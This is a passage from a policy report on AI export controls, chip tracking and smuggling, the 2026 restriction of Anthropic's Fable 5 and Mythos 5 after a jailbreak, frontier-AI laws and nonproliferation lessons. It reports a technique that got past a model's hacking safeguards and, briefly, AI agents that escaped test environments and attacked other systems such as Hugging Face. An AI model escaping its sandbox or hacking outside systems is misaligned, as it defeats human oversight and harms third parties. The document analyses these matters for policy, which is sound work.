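Signals take indirect routes and travel through fibre at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the chip is usually much closer than the limit. Hendrycks and colleagues expect to locate a chip to within tens to hundreds of kilometres. That is usually enough to identify the country, but Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a check there would need a nearby landmark.

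The method locates whatever device sends the reply. Each chip therefore needs a secret key that its owner can't extract, or a cheap computer in Singapore could answer for a chip in Shenzhen. An owner could also disconnect the chip, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a fresh authorisation. But whoever issued the authorisations could then switch off a customer's data centre, which might drive foreign buyers to other suppliers.

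The chip industry has publicly questioned whether this is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, recalls staff at Nvidia, a member of the association, telling him privately that they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports his account, which nobody at Nvidia has confirmed.

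### Checking who rents the chips

Even a perfectly accurate location check wouldn't show who was using the chip. A company in Beijing can rent computing power in Malaysia without owning any hardware there. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that there is "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and having them (Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*).

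Cloud companies are best placed to make the identity checks that Microsoft wants the law to require. They also know how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and they can notice when several customers pay from one account. But they may not know what the chips are computing, and a small job looks like millions of others. A provider also has little reason to report a customer who pays well, and the Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, would allow providers to report suspected misuse but not require it, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

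American officials began to study these rentals in the summer, after Kimi K3 drew attention to them (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). A rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence for chips if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among linked sites. Existing providers have 90 days to get a licence.

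TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a standard unit, has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States. Rogelberg cites an estimate from the Center for Technology and Statecraft that these provide about 13 percent of China's remote access to American chips. Most of that goes to ByteDance, which will be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips by the end of 2026, though this estimate is very uncertain and ranges from 10,000 to 200,000. Leaving this route open makes some sense, because American agencies can watch a data centre at home more easily than one in Malaysia. The Carnegie Endowment thinks this is why Chinese companies prefer to rent elsewhere.

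### How many chips smugglers have moved

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Known cases of evasion have involved anywhere from a few dozen chips to tens of thousands.

| Case | Quantity | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employees of the server maker Supermicro | $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips sent to a front company | US indictment, which explicitly puts $510 million of servers in China |
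| Megaspeed | About 50,000 chips unaccounted for | Press investigation |
| Smuggling through Taiwan and Japan | 74 servers reached China; authorities stopped 56 | Taiwanese indictments |
| Shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia | 50 shipments worth $13.4 million, 2023–25 | Trade records |
| Purchases by Chinese universities and institutes | At least 56 chips worth $1.7 million, July 2025 to January 2026 | Chinese government records |

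The Taiwanese figures come from Morales (2026), *64 Nvidia B300 servers routed through Japan for smuggling into China*, and the last two rows come from Kondi (2026), *Covert Compute*. Kondi counted only chips named in the documents and considers the totals almost certainly too low.

Epoch AI estimated the total number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first added up the chips that had allegedly left legitimate supply chains by the end of 2025, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. After discounting doubtful allegations and assuming that investigators had found about a quarter of all smuggling, it reached a median of 530,000. It separately multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each might handle, which gave 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's AI computing power, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

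Epoch AI's estimate depends heavily on the detection rate, which it took partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators had found 80 percent of the smuggling, the total would be much lower. The two methods also aren't fully independent, because some cases appear in both. The Center for a New American Security, CNAS (2025), had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Epoch AI's figure for that year is 169,000, but Epoch AI took part of its method from CNAS, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

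### Frontier projects and eight chips in a basement

The buyers in the table were in China. A terrorist group would need far fewer chips, because it could download a model somebody else had trained.

| Task | Chips needed |
| --- | --- |
| Train GPT-4, a frontier model of 2023 | About 25,000 |
| Train one frontier model in 2030 | Possibly millions |
| Fine-tune every weight of a trillion-weight model | Roughly 200 H100s |
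| Fine-tune a small add-on to that model | Roughly 8 to 16 H100s |
| Run that model | 8 H100s |
| Fine-tune a 6.9-billion-weight model | 2, for about 17 hours |

The training figures come from CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, and the last row is the attack that O'Brien and colleagues tried on their filtered models. The other figures are estimates based on memory size. A trillion weights compressed to half a byte each take up 500 gigabytes, which fits in the 640 gigabytes of a standard server with eight H100s. Ordinary fine-tuning of every weight needs about 16 bytes per weight, or 16,000 gigabytes, which takes 200 H100s. Training a small add-on leaves the original weights unchanged and needs little more memory than running the model. Newer chips hold more, so the number of chips needed is falling.

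Toner is right that export controls can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement. If enforcement had stopped 99.9 percent of the chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved into China, the rest would still have filled about 80 eight-chip servers. The eight servers that got past the authorities in the Japanese part of the Taiwanese case would be more than enough for a terrorist group, though nobody could train a frontier model on them. A group could also buy chips legally in many countries, or rent them in amounts far below the November threshold.

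Her claim that controls can limit frontier projects is less well supported. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power is about as much as xAI, a leading American developer, had at the end of 2025. That could in principle have supplied a whole frontier company, although the chips went to many buyers. Chinese developers' models have also stayed within four to seven months of the best closed models at hacking.

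Still, China has much less computing power than it would probably have bought in an open market. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that it has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled and rented chips. The United States will produce more than twice that number of B300s this year, and each B300 is several years newer and considerably faster than an H100. Export controls don't explain the whole gap, because the Chinese government has also restricted imports of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that Washington allowed.

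The main benefit of chip controls against terrorism is indirect. They may slow the developers who publish model weights, which would delay when a terrorist group can download a dangerous model. Once the weights are public, the controls do very little to stop the group from using them. They might limit how many copies the group can run at once, which matters more for attacking thousands of networks than for getting advice on a biological weapon.

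### The AI Diffusion Rule and what followed

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and treated countries differently according to how far Washington trusted them. The rule, which BIS published as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, also added a control on the weights of certain closed models. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted security conditions. Most exporters had until 15 May to comply.

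One clear advantage of a worldwide system is that smugglers can't move to a country outside it. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) objected to the breadth this required, complaining that country quotas would cover a vast range of mainstream products, including consumer ones, whatever the buyer's purpose or the size of the cluster.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* recounts its reasons, which were the burden on industry, harm to innovation and resentment among partner countries given "second-tier" status. The administration issued guidance to help exporters recognise smuggling, but the replacement rule it had promised took far longer. In January 2026 it also loosened the controls on China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing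 Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for certain chips with case-by-case review. One condition limits a product's shipments to China and Macau to half of what American customers receive.

The November 2026 rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule but brought back part of its reach by requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. For 18 months before the new rule, the US government had no broad replacement for the one it had dropped, while evidence of smuggling through Southeast Asia accumulated.

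Congress is now close to passing its own controls. On 8 December the text of the annual defence bill included the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, which together would restrict exports of chips and the machines that make them. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass them within days. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*).

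The Chip Security Act deals with the location of exported chips. The version a House committee approved in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on these chips, and let it choose among inspections, location signals and other methods. If the final text keeps that deadline, the requirement may not apply until late 2027. It would also do little about chips already in China, whose owners have no reason to install tracking software.

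### Signs that a control is failing

Malaysian officials stopped a $12.2 million shipment of AI servers declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). More seizures like this could mean better enforcement or more smuggling, so they are a poor measure of either.

Mismatched records are more informative. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries' trade figures often differ slightly, but rarely by a factor of six.

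Sellers' behaviour is another clue. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through Hong Kong. If they advertise openly, they presumably don't expect punishment. Prices would also be worth tracking, since Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If that premium shrank while demand stayed high, it would probably mean smuggling had become easier.

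Officials can also check finished AI models for traces of restricted chips. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. Such traces show that a developer got access to the chips but not how, since they might have been smuggled or rented abroad.

Finally, smugglers change routes. Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote the estimate of Chinese rentals, expects the new Southeast Asian licences to push them towards Japan, Taiwan and Europe. The Taiwanese case shows that some had already reached Japan. A country may have no recorded smuggling only because nobody has checked.

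### Why a fixed threshold wears out

Even a perfectly enforced limit on computing power loses its effect as training methods improve. In an invented case, training a model with a hazardous capability takes 25,000 H100s 90 days. A company that stays just under the November threshold, with 750 H100s, would need more than eight years:

25,000 × 90 ÷ 750 = 3,000 days

Pilz and colleagues reported that better algorithms halved the computing power required for image recognition every nine months. At that rate, the computing power needed to train the model would fall sixteenfold in three years, and the same 750 chips could train it in about 188 days. Algorithms for language models may improve at a different rate, and distillation could shorten the time further.

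Measuring the limit in TPP accounts for faster chips but not for better algorithms. Newer chips have higher scores, so it takes fewer of them to reach the threshold, and the rule doesn't need rewriting for every hardware generation.

To keep blocking the model in this example, the government would have to cut the threshold sixteenfold, to the equivalent of about 47 H100s. At that level it would be checking university laboratories and medium-sized businesses.

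## Putting restrictions into law

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two finished AI models for the first time. It used export law, as it does for chips, but applied it to a service that customers use over the internet. The controls lasted 18 days. They show how quickly a government can act against a model it considers dangerous, and what can go wrong when it has no standing rules to follow.

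### From a voluntary order to a ban in ten days

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on testing the most capable models. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft had allowed 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. The order's section on frontier models specifies that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Officials had 60 days to design the system, so it didn't exist yet when Anthropic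 released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June.

Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reconstruct what happened next. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models, not only Anthropic's. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models.

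Just after 5 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had turned off both models for everyone, including the vetted American defenders who were using Mythos 5 to find flaws in critical software.

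On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day with the new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to provide computing power for joint research. In his letter, quoted by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman for Reuters, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

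### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The administration blamed Anthropic for refusing to cooperate. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable 5, but he declined, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a senior official as calling export controls "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to work with the government. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the model's full hacking abilities.

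A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take the model down, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later reran the examples in Amazon's report. Several older models found the same flaws, and all eight models it tested, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single demonstration of an attack.

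Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a strong interest in getting its product back. But it named the models it had tested, so Amazon or the government could check the result. It also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The claim of a full bypass comes from administration officials, and Fox Business gives no technical details to support it. On the public evidence, Anthropic's description of the jailbreak is more convincing, though that doesn't settle whether it answered the government's first call properly.

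Officials may also have had other reasons. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one unnamed person who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that nobody had raised this in the talks about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a government-approved list of 111. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of Chinese ties. An official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*).

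Each of these worries needs a different remedy. A better classifier fixes a jailbreak but does nothing about an untrustworthy partner or a badly defended government network. The letter gave Anthropic no specific details, so the company couldn't know which problem it had to solve.

In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) identifies a choice that the government made without announcing it. It could restrict a model only when the model gives an adversary something new, which is close to a test of uplift, or it could restrict any model with a sensitive capability, whatever else is available. Comparing a model with others takes a lot of current technical knowledge, so Hoefer expects agencies to drift towards the second, broader test, which is easier to apply. Under that test, nearly every frontier model might need a licence.

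Hoefer takes the broader test seriously because a government can't recall a capability that has already spread. This is a good argument for controlling published weights. It is weaker for a hosted model, because the provider can switch it off. Anthropic did so within five hours of receiving the letter, though users still have the answers they had already received.

### Whether asking a model a question is an export

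Lutnick's letter relied on two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The first, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second lets the Commerce Department tell a company by letter that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Mayer Brown finds a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services but no precedent for using that worry to restrict every foreign person.

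If an engineer in Texas shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague, American law already treats that as an export to the colleague's home country. The Commerce Department extended this treatment to the use of a hosted model, even though the weights stay on Anthropic's servers.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives several reasons to doubt that this counts. The rules require a "release" of technology, and in 2016 the department explained that potential access isn't a release. It has also classified cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to let Commerce control remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. The November 2026 rule on rented chips has a stronger legal basis because it requires a licence for exporting the chips themselves.

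Commerce could reply that a foreign developer who can use a model can also distil it. The Harvard essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it, but the rules don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers a different theory, in which a dangerous answer is controlled technology because it contains information needed to build attack tools. That theory would cover only the dangerous answers, so to justify banning all use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop them.

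Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the organisation LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". No court has ruled on the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5 and sued on 23 June, arguing that the order went beyond the export-control statute. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that the company dropped the case once access returned. The department could therefore send a similar letter, and a developer would again have to comply before contesting it.

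### What a letter does that a law can't, and the reverse

The obvious advantage of a letter is speed. Only about a day passed between Jassy's call and the ban, and a legislature can't act that fast. If the jailbreak had really enabled anyone to attack a power grid, a day would have mattered a great deal.

But few people checked the decision. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies hadn't formally reviewed it and weren't legally required to. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, warned of "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that such reversals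 undercut safety efforts in other countries too.

The letter also affected companies that had not received one. On 26 June, at the government's request, another developer released its new models only to a small group of partners. The developer called this a short-term step while officials worked out a repeatable process. Complying with the executive order was still voluntary, but every developer now knew what might happen if it refused.

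Standing laws give developers notice of what they have to do. Four of them matter most here.

| Law | Covers | What developers must report, and when | Parts that bear on misuse by others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue | A public safety framework, reviewed yearly; critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The framework must cover expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction and the security of unreleased weights |
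| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | A public safety framework; critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Much the same as California |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from the start of 2027) | Large frontier developers | Duties similar to California's, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 | An outsider examines the company's compliance |
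| EU AI Act (enforceable for these models since August 2026) | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; extra duties for "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Serious incidents without undue delay | Adversarial testing, reduction of systemic risks, protection of the model against theft |

The New York details come from The Paypers' November 2026 article *New York RAISE Act*. The law firm Morrison Foerster says in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that Illinois is the first state to require such audits.

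California's law mainly requires disclosure. A large developer writes its own framework, including its own thresholds for danger, and must follow it or risk a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The state can't stop a release. A developer with a weak framework can fully comply with the law, though journalists and rivals can read the framework and object.

SB 53 also has a gap that matters for rogue actors, because it counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. A criminal group could steal a frontier model in March and first use it in June, and the theft might not trigger a report until somebody was hurt, when defenders would have lost three months of preparation. Europe's rules are better on this point. The code of practice that accompanies the AI Act asks signatories to report serious security breaches, including stolen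 weights, within five days, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two.

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). It has yet to show how it will use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, because their AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the law's exemption for research covers such tests. If they are right, the EU cannot act against a model until it is on sale, even though its developer knows least about it during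 the weeks of testing before then.

The thresholds in these laws will become outdated for the same reason as a fixed limit on chips. If the necessary computing power halves every nine months, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about two and a half years. A developer could then reproduce it without coming under California's law. The drafters anticipated some of this. From 2027 a California state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, and the European Commission can change its threshold or designate a model that falls below it.

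The state laws could also disappear. In December 2025 Trump signed an order aimed at pre-empting state AI laws, and Lathrop GPM, a law firm, describes the June order as building on it. An executive order can't repeal a state's statute by itself, so the threat comes from lawsuits and Congress. If Congress removed the state laws without replacing them, letters like Lutnick's would be among the few binding tools left in the United States.

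### Promises that lapse and promises that harden

A company can withdraw a voluntary commitment when it becomes expensive. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause, even if other developers did not, when a model's dangers exceeded what its safeguards could handle. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast the field moved. That may well be true, but the same argument applied when Anthropic made the commitment. In November more than a thousand people signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the Center for AI Safety, which organised it, cited the dropped commitment.

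Anthropic still slows down when it chooses to. The same month, it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But outsiders can't count on such delays, because they don't know whether the company will choose to delay again when a competitor is ahead.

SB 53 makes some promises binding by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A developer can still change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, so today a company could abandon a promise to pause without breaking the law. The requirement to follow published frameworks may also encourage companies to promise less.

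The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) The accord had no firm dates for audits at first, but the administration has since added some. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors before they know what the standards require.

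Deadlines make it easier to see when a company has broken its word, but they don't create a penalty. The accord would become much harder to abandon if a law referred to its standards, or if large customers and insurers demanded the audits. Otherwise, the next administration could drop it as easily as this one dropped its predecessor's chip rule.

### Proposals for permanent powers

Several proposals would give the US government standing authority over frontier models. In July 2026, days after news broke that OpenAI's escaped models had attacked Hugging Face, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Mayer Brown suggests a smaller change within existing export law. Once officials know which technical features worry them, they could publish a control on any model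 with those features, so that every developer could read the same rule.

Amodei has made the most detailed proposals of any developer's chief executive. Rozenshtein notes that days before Lutnick's letter arrived, Amodei had called for a government power to block the deployment of models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined legislation for frontier developers with these parts:

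- mandatory risk assessments and testing by outsiders;
- evaluators who work inside the companies;
- a government power to block risky training;
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one.

He opposes a general pause. Testing and inside evaluators would help most against rogue actors, because they could find a dangerous capability or a weak safeguard before release. The wait mainly addresses the speed of AI development, though it would also give defenders more time to prepare for the next model.

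Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape rules to keep out competitors. Axios reported the charge in December in *AI leaders beg*. The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion earlier in the year, can afford compliance staff that a new company can't. But the plan's compulsory wait would most hurt the company with the strongest model, which is often Anthropic. Its power to block risky training could protect the leaders if officials used it mostly against companies trying to catch up. Congress could reduce that danger by keeping the companies out of decisions about individual models.

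R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, worries about overreach. It argues that all software has flaws, and wonders after the June case whether the government can now shut off a model whenever someone reports one. The case gives that worry some support. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities, and the defence secretary, whose department was in a legal fight with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the ban. A statute could prevent some of this by requiring written technical findings from a body such as CAISI, expiry within weeks, and a quick appeal to a judge. These requirements would slow an emergency order slightly but needn't stop it, since the findings and the appeal could follow within days.

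Smaller firms face two kinds of harm. One is the cost of compliance. A hypothetical $2 million audit would equal 0.4 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million and 10 percent for one that earns $20 million. The state laws avoid most of this by placing their main duties on large companies. The other is losing a model they depend on, as Legion did, though it had done nothing wrong. A revenue threshold doesn't help such customers, but advance notice and time to switch to another model would.

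Exempting small developers is risky because a company with little revenue can still publish a dangerous model's weights. A better rule would exempt small companies from paperwork but still require a safety test once their model reaches a set level of hazardous capability. The government could pay for the test, which would cost it far less than responding to a leak.

These American proposals would do little about a model that a foreign company trains and publishes abroad. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading, but that the United States can regulate it at home without stifling competition. A 90-day wait in California would not slow a laboratory in Beijing, so the case for long waits depends partly on whether China would accept something similar.

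## Getting rival states to agree, and keeping agreements working

National laws can't control models published abroad, so a government that wants to keep a hazardous capability from terrorists needs help from other governments, including rivals. Rivals have cooperated this way before, even during an arms race. In 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of a treaty to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons.

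### The yearly work of controlling nuclear material

The result was the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Members review the treaty about every five years, but the 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed document. Pan and Cheng see these forums as gridlocked or held back by the need for consensus. The routine controls have continued because other bodies run them.

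The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) makes about 3,000 inspections and similar visits a year. Each country keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and inspectors compare these with their own measurements, seals and camera footage. They look for the loss of a "significant quantity", which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For the material that is easiest to turn into a bomb, they aim to detect such a loss within a month.

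This system once had a large gap, because inspectors mostly checked the places that countries had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War they learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited for years. In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and test for traces of undeclared work. Each country has to accept it separately, and some still haven't.

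The Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinates controls on nuclear exports. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. France was then preparing to sell Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium, and no exporter wanted to lose contracts by being stricter than its competitors, so the suppliers agreed on common rules. Today the group's 48 governments keep shared lists of goods that need an export licence and tell one another about refused sales, so a rejected buyer can't simply try the next country. In 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, the group added equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses to the lists.

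The Nunn–Lugar programme, named after two American senators, began in 1991 as the Soviet Union collapsed. American money paid for secure storage, fences and sensors, and helped take more than 7,600 nuclear warheads out of service. A related programme gave weapons scientists civilian work. Russia let the main agreement lapse in 2013 and ended most of the remaining joint security work a year and a half later. Sensors still break and guards still retire, but Russia has had to handle the upkeep alone since then, and the United States can no longer see how well it is done.

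### What the Khan network got past

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them in Pakistan's bomb programme. From the late 1980s his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. It ordered parts from manufacturers in countries with weak export rules, including one in Malaysia, and shipped them through Dubai. Authorities did not intercept a ship carrying parts to Libya until October 2003.

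Controls on uranium did not stop Khan from copying designs, but they limited what his customers could do with them. Libya bought thousands of parts and a bomb design but never got a working enrichment plant. A group that obtained a model's weights would have a much easier time, because even a very large model fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail and could run on one rented server.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to have laws against terrorists and other non-state actors acquiring weapons of mass destruction. Pan and Cheng want governments to affirm that this duty extends to AI that could help with such weapons. That would avoid years of negotiating a new treaty, but it wouldn't cover hacking, and countries that enforce the resolution poorly now would probably enforce the extension poorly too. They don't expect the IAEA to take on the job,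 because it has no mandate to monitor AI models and can't update its guidance as fast as the models change.

### How the Australia Group revises its lists

Chemical and biological controls need more frequent changes because chemists and biologists keep finding new methods. The Australia Group began in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons made partly from ingredients that Western companies had sold it. Its members, 42 countries and the European Union, maintain common lists of chemicals, organisms, toxins and equipment. Experts propose changes, and the members adopt them by consensus, usually at a yearly meeting. Each government then amends its own export rules.

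In 2020, two years after a nerve-agent attack in the English town of Salisbury, members added ingredients for that family of agents to the list. In 2021 they added software for machines that build DNA, so a list of this kind can cover more than physical goods. But the two-year delay after Salisbury is several times the current open-weight lag for hacking, so an AI list updated that slowly would often cover a capability only after anyone could download it.

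The group also has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention has them, but the Biological Weapons Convention doesn't, and talks on adding them collapsed in 2001. Michael O'Hanlon, writing in the Brookings collection on non-state actors, thinks AI, like biology, will be hard to control because computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that make other arms control easier.

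### Why encryption controls gave way

In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon. Companies could generally export only products with keys of up to 40 bits, which allow about 1.1 trillion combinations. That limit became outdated as computers got faster. In 1995 a French student broke a 40-bit key in eight days, using idle time on about 120 computers. In 1998 a campaign group built a machine for under $250,000 that took less than three days to break a 56-bit key, which has 65,536 times as many combinations.

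By then foreign customers had other suppliers. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. People had also posted strong encryption programs online, American software companies were losing sales, and judges had begun to treat source code as protected speech. In January 2000 the government allowed exports of strong encryption to most buyers after a single review.

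The weak versions remained in use after the policy ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using old export-grade keys, then break them. A government that forces companies to keep a weaker product in circulation may endanger its own citizens.

### Which of these supports AI has

The older regimes lasted longest where exporters controlled something scarce, inspectors could find it, and the main suppliers wanted to deny it to the same buyers.

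| Support | Nuclear | Chemical and biological | Encryption | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scarce physical input | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Some ingredients, organisms and equipment | None | Chips, mainly for training |
| Inspection | IAEA | Chemical weapons only | None | None between states |
| Suppliers with a common interest | Strong, with exceptions | Strong among members | Weak | Partial |

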